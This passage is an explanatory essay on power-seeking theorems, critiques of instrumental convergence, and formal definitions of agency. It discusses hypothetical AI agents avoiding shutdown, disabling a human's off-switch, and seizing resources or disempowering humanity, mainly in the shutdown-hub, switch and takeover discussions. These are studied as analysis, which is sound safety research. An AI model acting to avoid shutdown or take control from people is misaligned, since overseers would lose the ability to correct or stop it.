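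The result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most": a claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. They prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another, in this sense, if it offers a copy of the other's options under different labels. They also prove that very patient agents tend not to end up in any given state that they could stay in forever. Since they can't leave shutdown, such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations.

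These results could have turned out differently, because POWER isn't defined as whatever an optimal agent chooses. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. An observer can calculate POWER without knowing what the agent will do or how many copies it will leave, so POWER passes the independence test.

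### How the description changes the answer

Now suppose the agent is a robot that can shut down in any of five rooms. The model above has one shutdown state, but we could just as well list five, one for each room, each with its own random reward. Only three of the eight end states then lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub is optimal for 3/8 of reward functions, and shutting down becomes the power-seeking action.

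| How the model describes shutdown | POWER of shutdown | POWER of the hub | Share of goals for which the hub is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end state | 1/2 | 3/4 | 75% |
| Five end states, and the robot chooses | 5/6 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| Five end states, and chance decides | 1/2 | 3/4 | 85% |

In the bottom row the robot can't choose the room, so shutting down is worth the average of five rewards. That average is rarely very high, so the hub is the better choice more often than before. Extra states therefore count as extra power only if the agent can choose among them.

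The top two rows have the same robot and building and differ only in the assumption about goals. Giving each room its own random reward means that a typical goal depends heavily on where the robot shuts down. The room would not matter if the robot's only goal were to deliver parcels, since it delivers none from any of the five rooms. If every goal treated the rooms alike, the figure would return to 75%. So POWER can be defined without knowing a particular agent's goal, but not without assuming how likely different goals are and which differences between outcomes they reflect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, shutdown has the most POWER.

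The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same weakness against the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so offering it to AI systems would be an easy way to make them safe. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, but would then have given up counting states and could no longer infer that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

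The second reply is better, and it requires the defender to concede less than Thorstad suggests. People mostly build AI systems to affect things outside the computer, such as deliveries, sales or software. An agent with a goal of that kind will value all dream states equally but some outside states more than others, so it has a reason to stay switched on. But this argument depends on a claim about which goals AI systems will have. It is essentially Omohundro's point about the chess robot, and the theorems add little to it.

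### Retargetability

These theorems are about optimal policies, and real AI systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to a much wider range of decision-making procedures, called "parametrically retargetable". Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

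In the hub example, an agent that always chooses the second-best end state goes to the hub just as often as an optimal agent, because 18 of the 24 ways of assigning four rewards put the second-best state beyond the hub. The result depends on how many outcomes lie on each side and how easily a change of rewards redirects the agent. A program that shuts down at midnight whatever its rewards is not retargetable, so counting reward functions can't help predict its behaviour. Turner also shows that the tendency strengthens as more power is at stake. If the hub led to 99 end states instead of three, going there would be optimal for 99% of reward functions.

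Useful training methods are often retargetable, because developers want to train systems for many different tasks. But a trained system doesn't necessarily adopt its reward function as its goal. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would produce different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore train power-seeking systems. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond anything they proved. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have since extended the theorems to trained agents.

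Retargetability also helps developers, because if they can redirect a system towards the hub by changing its rewards, they can also redirect it towards shutdown. The number of settings that lead to each outcome is a good guide to what will happen only if developers choose settings almost blindly or cannot predict their effects.

### From useful to pursued

Even if power would help with most goals, agents might not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims run together in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

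- Goal Realization: having certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The philosopher Gallow gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail.

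The hub example can include such drawbacks. Suppose an attempt to reach the hub fails one time in three, and failure leaves the agent in a state worth 0 under every goal. The attempt is then worth, on average, two-thirds of the best reward beyond the hub. It beats shutdown for exactly half of reward functions (2/3 × 3/4). The hub's POWER is still 3/4, but this modest risk removes the tendency to seek it.

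Power also has diminishing returns under these assumptions. A hub with three end states has a POWER of 0.75, one with nine has 0.9 and one with 99 has 0.99. An agent that already has 99 options gains at most 0.01 on average from any number of new ones, so it would accept very little risk to get them. This supports Thorstad's distinction between pursuing some power and pursuing all of it. But the result depends on the uniform distribution, under which most agents find something nearly perfect among 99 options. An agent that wanted one very rare outcome would still have a strong reason to expand its options.

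Gallow asks which choices a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia is more likely to make when nobody knows what it wants, and treats its desires as random. In a single choice between two actions, both are equally likely. Among three or more, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, for the same reason that the hub did better when chance picked the room. The effect can be mild, as in one example where the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.

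Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's current desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Instrumental convergence is about gaining things now to use them later. Single choices may seem a poor test of this, but the bias towards more choices later does cover such cases, and it is why most agents go to the hub. In an online discussion, though, Gallow pointed out that this bias can conflict with the bias against chance. An early move that opens up many options is part of many possible plans, but those plans are often less predictable. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.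 The hub example avoids this conflict because the result of every move is certain.

Another objection is that Bostrom's argument doesn't define what it means for power to "promote" a goal. It might mean making the agent more likely to achieve the goal, or fitting the goal in some other way. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds that neither kind of account supports the conclusion about danger.

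### How likely each goal is

The theorems count the rearrangements of a reward function, giving each equal weight. Thorstad calls such counts "motivationally inert", because an agent acts only on the goal it has. If shutting down earns a robot the most reward, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. The count matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those other goals, for instance because its designers made a small mistake.

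In his earlier paper, he illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady, mugging her, insulting her and murdering her. Three of these options are wrong, and most ways of rearranging the correct moral values among the options favour one of the wrong ones. But this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but their theorems don't measure how hard.

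Bostrom's argument relies here on his orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. But a goal can be possible without being likely. Gallow observes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire, but he assumes for the sake of argument that its desires are random.

Thorstad argues for expecting better goals because language models understand morality and instructions well. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In Thorstad's view, known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve much simpler systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Turner had already answered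 a similar objection by distinguishing knowledge from motivation, since an AI may know exactly what people wanted and still not do it. GPT-4o's refusal is good evidence of knowledge, but weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task in which harming people was useful.

Settling this requires finding out which goals training produces and how often, which neither side can do by counting reward functions. The answer could be alarming even if it doesn't favour power-seeking overall. Tarsney (2025) remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

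### Options that power cannot rank

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is true in the instrumental convergence thesis without relying on the details of Markov decision processes. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones.

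Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and that its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If that position's set of options extends the other's in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it unless all outcomes are equally good to the agent. This supports some familiar claims about survival and information, because an agent that stays alive can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and an agent that gains free information can always ignore it.

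Real choices are rarely so simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney considers broader definitions that rank more pairs of positions, for example by treating two sets of lotteries as equal if relabelling the outcomes turns one set into the other. But he proves that no ranking of *every* pair of positions can predict what random agents prefer.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

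| | Expected utility in position A | Expected utility in position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers A because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers B because it wants its one good outcome. No single ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices. POWER averages over goals, so it always gives a ranking, but that ranking depends on how many agents of each kind the distribution contains.

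Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so every agent that maximises expected utility would find it at least as good as any other position. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals, risks and the loss of a quiet private life. Even then, an agent that expects to do well anyway has little reason to gamble on seizing power, and one with a strong aversion to seizing it might refuse even when it would succeed.

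The theory is therefore less general than its supporters hoped, but its limits are less reassuring than its critics suggest. It is little help in predicting how an assistant would choose between two ordinary jobs, each with its own advantages. It is more useful for the rare situation that worries people most, provided that the agent has the right kind of goals and a realistic opportunity.

### Power to do things and power over people

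All these definitions measure what an agent can do, which is often called "power to". People who worry about AI mostly worry about "power over", meaning control over what other people can do or what happens to them. An agent can gain the first without the second. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them would accept another's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power comes at least partly at another's expense.

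Suppose a person can press a switch that shuts down the agent in the hub example. The agent could make its future more secure by fitting a spare battery, which harms nobody. It could also disable the switch, which takes away the person's control. Both actions can raise the agent's POWER, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

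Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that the case for AI risk relies on shifting between different meanings of "power", of which they distinguish three.

| Kind of power | Meaning | What one must know to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions | What people need and who controls it |
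| Goal-robust | Being well placed to achieve one's own goal even if circumstances change | The agent's goal and abilities |
| Goal-agnostic | Being well placed to achieve many different goals | How likely an observer thinks each goal is |

POWER belongs in the bottom row. Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable agent with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power, much as a chess player takes control of the centre before knowing how the game will end. But the threat to humanity comes from resource control, and whether seeking goal-robust power leads to resource control depends on the goal. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs some money, but may not want to spend years getting rich. The US president controls more resources than almost anyone, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball. An AI system that wanted to calculate digits of π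 might seize every chip factory, or it might decide that a thriving human economy was the most reliable source of better chips.

The authors don't find this very comforting. A system might see people as a threat to its survival, need the same raw materials as they do, or harm them as a side effect, the way people harm animals when they develop land. The authors personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

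An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals directly with resource control, dividing the universe into regions between which an agent moves resources to get the highest total value. Suppose that what happens in the region where people live can change the total by at most 10 units. If the agent can gain 12 units elsewhere by stripping that region, it will not leave the region's resources alone. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a very large weight, and then the agent would bring resources into it. Both outcomes are consistent with the model, so it can't be used to tell which is more likely.

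An agent that brings in resources might still take control away from people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, in which they can no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. A generous agent that made every important decision would disenfranchise people but might not incapacitate them. Anyone forecasting that AI will "disempower humanity" should specify which of these they mean, because each needs different evidence.

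### Counting goals and counting copies

A theorem about goals counts how many would make an agent seek power, but selection depends on how many copies the agents with each goal leave. Suppose 100 patient agents with random goals face the choice in the hub example. About 75 will avoid shutdown and 25 will accept it. If customers dislike agents that avoid shutdown, and make one copy of each of those but three of each agent that accepts it, the next round has 75 of both kinds. In the round after that, only a quarter avoid shutdown. If avoiding shutdown instead led to two copies and accepting it to one, the share that avoid it would rise from 75% to about 86% in a single round. The theorem holds in both cases. If goals really were random, it might describe the population that selection starts with, but it does not show which agents selection favours.

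POWER can still give a selection argument a trait to test. A researcher could fix the list of states and the distribution of goals in advance, offer AI systems a series of choices and record how often each system picks the action with more POWER. That would satisfy the independence test, and the constancy test too if the researcher kept the same list and distribution throughout. The formula doesn't measure whether successors keep the tendency.

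The variation test is harder to meet. Instrumental convergence makes its strongest prediction when near-absolute power is within reach, because almost every agent that maximises expected utility would then want it. But if almost every agent makes the same choice, selection has little variation to act on. The two arguments are therefore strongest in different circumstances. Selection could have a large effect on how systems behave in ordinary situations, where different goals lead them to make different choices. In the extreme case, it would have to act earlier, on whether systems have goals of this kind at all and whether they ever get such an opportunity.

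Customers are also likely to select for one kind of power. A general-purpose assistant sells well because it can carry out a wide range of requests, which is close to having high POWER when the goals are drawn from customers' requests. Under the constancy test, this is not evidence that competition favours taking power from people. An assistant that books a flight and stops may be just as capable as one that also keeps the customer's password for later.

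## Defining agency, and whether selection can favour it

POWER measures what an optimal agent could achieve, so applying it to an AI system assumes that the system is an agent. Agency roughly means acting towards goals. Some researchers treat it as a property that a system has or lacks, while others treat it as a description that helps predict what a system will do. If it is only a description, it is unclear how selection could favour it, because selection acts on differences between systems.

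Three cases illustrate the disagreement: a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold, an ant colony that finds food although no ant plans the search, and a language model that works for hours on a task such as repairing a large program.

### Agency as a useful prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer taking the "physical stance" uses the laws of physics and knowledge of what the thing is made of. An observer taking the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. For Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts it well. A falling stone fails this standard, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

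Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues a goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and then calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, and D is the probability of the same behaviour if it is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

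They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons, while a device chose each move based on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

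Two other runs are harder to interpret. In one, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured a device over an agent with a single fixed goal, but strongly favoured an agent that could change goals over a device, so the result depended on what the observer assumed about agents. In the other, the triangle moved at random, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, but the method has no third category.

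Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that supports the intentional stance. Its rule, "if it is cold, start heating", and its goal, "keep the room near 20°", are about equally short, so neither description has a clear advantage. For an ant colony, predicting that it will use the shorter route to the food may be easier than working out what thousands of ants will do as they follow one another's scent. The case is stronger for complex software. Orseau and colleagues cite the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. It only reacted to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters. Similarly, "it is trying to make the program pass its tests" may be the most practical way to predict what a language model will do during a long repair.

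On this definition, an unchanged system can stop being an agent because somebody finds a better mechanical explanation of it. Anyone making a selection argument would therefore have to specify the competing explanations in advance. The method is also hard to apply outside toy problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds.

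### Agency as sensitivity to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. The paper criticises definitions that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and blocks the flow as well as any agent could. The rock is not an agent under the paper's definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

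They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square the other 10%.

| | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
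| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese is usually on the left instead | 30% | 70% |
| Ice usually reverses the mouse's direction | 30% | 70% |

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, meaning the rule that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse decides.
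2. Change one mechanism at a time, let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and record whether its way of deciding changes. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left in both of the lower rows.
3. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
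4. Make the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. If it then stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.
5. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal. Together they identify an agent.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The system's policy no longer adapts after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

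A language model is harder to classify, because it can respond to new information without its parameters changing. Suppose a model repairing a program reads that the command it uses to delete temporary files now also deletes the user's documents. If it switches commands to protect the documents, it passes the test for that outcome. It might still ignore a change in how its work affects other people's computers. The test therefore identifies agency with respect to particular outcomes. A system can pass it with the narrow, context-bound kind of goal that Boudry contrasts with the drives of living things.

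An ant colony passes the test if it changes routes when someone lengthens its usual path, and if the change depends on how much food the routes bring in. No single ant needs to compare the routes. It is less clear whether the agent is the colony or the individual ants. In one example in *Discovering Agents*, a robot and a human share a goal, and the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. It could merge ants in the same way, although many people would call that the right answer for a colony.

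The test can also reveal influence that designers overlooked. Some researchers had proposed making content recommenders safer by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that if the user model is learned from past data, the system's policy still depends on how recommendations change people's opinions. The policy would adapt if people reacted differently, so the system may be steering their opinions in a goal-directed way. Such steering is closer to power over people than anything the POWER formula measures.

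### Agency as a matter of degree

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a standard decision process it is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s, β) − log(1/k) ) ]

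- d is the decision that the system makes, s is what it observes first, and k is the number of options it has.
- p(d | s, β) is the probability of that decision according to a model of a goal-seeker. The model assumes a certain level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible.
- β sets the level of success. At zero the model chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the best option. The observer uses whichever β predicts the system best.
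- log(1/k) is the score of a pure guess, which the formula subtracts.
- Σ adds up the results for all the decisions, and E averages over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A guess that gives each side 50% has an average of log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

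A working thermostat also scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of keeping a room near 20°, since it always makes the right one of two choices. If the thermostat is stuck on, in a room that is too cold half the time and too hot the other half, it scores zero for that goal but 0.69 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

The score also depends on the unit being measured, such as a single ant or its whole colony. Suppose 80% of ants take the shorter of two paths. Each ant's choice then scores 0.19, but the colony scores 0.69 if an observer records only which path most of the ants use and it is always the shorter one.

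Scores also grow with the number of decisions. A system that makes the better of two choices only 60% of the time, over 100 separate decisions, scores about 2.0, nearly three times as much as the perfect mouse, which makes one decision. Comparisons between AI systems should therefore use the same set of tasks. The difficulty of the goal also affects the score. In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues found that optimal behaviour scored lower as they enlarged the target area, because more of the possible policies would have done well anyway.

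To score how goal-directed a language model is, the observer has to choose outcomes other than the text itself. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly "goal-directed" towards producing those outputs, so a score based on the text would be meaningless. When the model repairs a program, a better outcome to measure would be whether the program passes its tests. But if the model is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

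MEG also can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, MEG must rate the system at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. MEG might therefore fail to distinguish a system that seeks control of a server to finish a task from one that seeks control for its own sake. This may be an advantage for someone trying to prevent a takeover of the server, because MEG can detect the attempt without identifying the final goal.

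### Agency relative to a frame

These methods all require an observer to choose something first, such as the rival explanations, the variables or the possible goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable, because each of the four properties that define an agent on a common account depends on a choice.

| Property of an agent | What the observer must choose | Example |
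|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A thermostat alone, or with its heater |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball moves a wall |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A rock might have the "goal" of rolling downhill |
| It adapts its actions to pursue the goal | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule may give different outputs for different inputs |

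They call a full set of these choices a reference frame. Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame. The ant colony's status also changes when the boundary moves from the ant to the nest. For the language model, the boundary might contain only the parameters, or also its notes to itself, its tools and the person who approves each step.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The part about goals is the most convincing, because every behaviour achieves some goal unless we restrict what counts as one. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their verdicts depend on which variables a model includes.

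Agency can be real, and selection can act on it, even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too. A gazelle running fast relative to the ground may be moving slowly relative to a cheetah beside it. Selection can still favour fast gazelles, and biologists can test this if they always measure speed relative to the ground. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speed between frames, while nobody has such rules for agency or an agreed way to choose the best frame. But a selection argument only has to use the same frame throughout. An argument fails this requirement if its premise is about a company together with its AI systems and its conclusion is about the AI systems alone.

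### Treating selection as the agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agency. One treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when they say that a bird sings to attract a mate. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent, a "Mother Nature" that chooses among designs. Okasha thinks it is more defensible to treat organisms as agents, provided that an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits work together towards one overall goal. An ant colony may satisfy this condition better than a group of animals that compete to breed.

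People discussing AI often say that a model "wants" to finish its task, and also that the market "wants" models that users can't stop using. The second statement describes the combined effect of buyers' choices. It does not attribute any goal to the models, which might keep users coming back without representing that outcome at all. Selection can't favour agency in this second sense, because it belongs to the selection process and no system in the population has more of it than another.

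### When selection favours agency

Suppose two warehouse robots each move 100 parcels an hour. One follows fixed routes. The other replans whenever the consequences of its movements change, and the extra computing makes it 10% more expensive. If the shelves never move, buyers will prefer the cheaper robot, so selection works against agency in the causal sense. Both robots take the best routes, so they have the same MEG score, and selection neither favours nor disfavours agency by that measure. If the shelves move every week and the fixed robot's output falls to 60 parcels an hour, buyers will probably prefer the one that replans. Whether selection favours agency therefore depends on the definition used and on how often the environment changes.

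The causal definition also makes the unit of selection unclear. If a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, customers who choose between thermostats are not choosing between agents. They may still be selecting among design teams, since a team that adapts its products to new heaters will stay in business longer. In that case the trait belongs to the product line rather than to any individual thermostat.

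The AI safety researcher John Wentworth hoped to replace such case-by-case reasoning with general results. In *Selection Theorems*, posted as johnswentworth (2021), he proposed looking for theorems about the kinds of agent that selection favours across a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a summary of the programme, gives non-biological examples of selection, such as a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others, and traders who thrive or go bankrupt. Wentworth wanted to discover an agent's "type signature", meaning what sort of thing a goal or a world model is and how the parts fit together.

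The best-known candidates are coherence theorems. Suppose a trader will pay $1 to swap an apple for a banana, $1 to swap the banana for a cherry, and $1 to swap the cherry for the apple. After three swaps, the trader has the same apple and $3 less. Coherence theorems show, under various assumptions, that an agent nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it were maximising the average value of a single utility function. The result is weaker for systems with internal states, which can behave like a committee whose members have different utility functions and still avoid exploitation, as long as no other strategy would be better for one member without being worse for another.

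These results show that one strategy does at least as well as another in every case and better in some. As *Selection Theorems* acknowledges, they do not directly concern selection. Expecting selection to favour the better strategy, "all else equal", is a further step, and other things are often not equal. If consistent preferences cost the trader $5 in extra thinking, and exploiters would take only $3, the inconsistent trader ends up richer. Selection also can't favour the better strategy until somebody builds a system that uses it.

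The user DragonGod, who reviewed the post and was otherwise enthusiastic about the programme, raised a more basic objection. Coherence theorems assume that preferences never change, don't depend on how an agent reached its position and cover every pair of options. People don't satisfy these conditions, and neither do some systems that are fairly hard to exploit, such as financial markets. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, because a language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful without fitting the usual picture of an agent. He suggested asking what kinds of object an optimisation process produces, agents or not. This would improve selection arguments, because a theorem that assumes every member of the population is an agent may show which agents do best but can't show that selection favours agents over other systems.

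### What a general agent must learn

Two results from Google DeepMind come closer to what Wentworth wanted, because they assume only that a system is competent and prove something about what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals from a large set. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate. They prove that such an agent's policy contains a world model.

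*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that the term is used for video generators, simulators and several other kinds of model. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action.

Their proof shows how to extract this estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter tells it to push the door ten times. The robot can succeed by getting at most r openings or by getting more than r, and its actions show which it is aiming for. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a competent robot aims for that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. The experimenter learns, without looking inside the robot, that it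 expects about seven openings in ten pushes.

If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent that handles goals 51 steps long yields an estimate of that probability accurate to within 0.1. An agent with half the best possible success rate yields the same accuracy if it handles goals 101 steps long. Even mediocre agents therefore need accurate knowledge of their environment to handle long tasks. The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the models extracted from them were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

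The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can fully observe and in which it can reach any state from any other. It does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities. For example, to choose between two doors, it only has to know which is more likely to open.

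Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a related result, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, about agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. An agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug needs to know how that drug affects diseases and symptoms. The theorem assumes the agent knows what has changed and can handle changes to all the relevant variables. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment, so it covers assessing a patient's risk but not treating the patient. Richens and Everitt expect that later work could remove this last restriction.

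Neither theorem implies that a thermostat has a world model, because it has only one goal, which extends no further than the next switch. An ant colony adapts to some changes, but nobody can give it a new goal and measure how well it does. A language model working through long tasks comes closest to meeting the theorems' conditions. However, it usually observes only part of its environment, and the proof about general agents does not cover that case.

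These results support a fairly strong claim about selection. If developers and customers keep the systems that succeed at many different long tasks, and those tasks meet the theorems' conditions, they will also select for accurate world models, because no system can succeed at those tasks without one. The claim passes the independence test, since an experimenter can extract the world model without counting copies of the system. But world models may vary little among systems that already perform equally well, which would leave selection little variation to act on.

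### Why a world model is not a drive for power

The agent in the 2025 theorem pursues whatever goal someone else gives it and has no goal of its own. If the next goal is to shut down, it uses the same knowledge to shut down. In the earlier hub example, the agents that avoided shutdown and the agents that accepted it could all have had the same model of the hub and the states beyond it. They differed in which end state they valued most.

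Richens and colleagues also say that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Some safety researchers propose building systems that are little more than world models, which would answer questions and never act. Such a system could predict how someone might seize power without tending to seize power itself.

Power-seeking requires several traits beyond a world model. Kenton and colleagues cite a stricter account of goal-directedness by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who lists self-awareness, planning, a concern with consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. Scale means caring about effects that are large, distant or far in the future. A model that repairs a program over several hours needs planning and flexibility, but it could do the job without caring what happens once the program works. Customers who choose models for their repairs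 therefore don't favour those that care about the distant future, unless that concern comes with a trait the customers do want.

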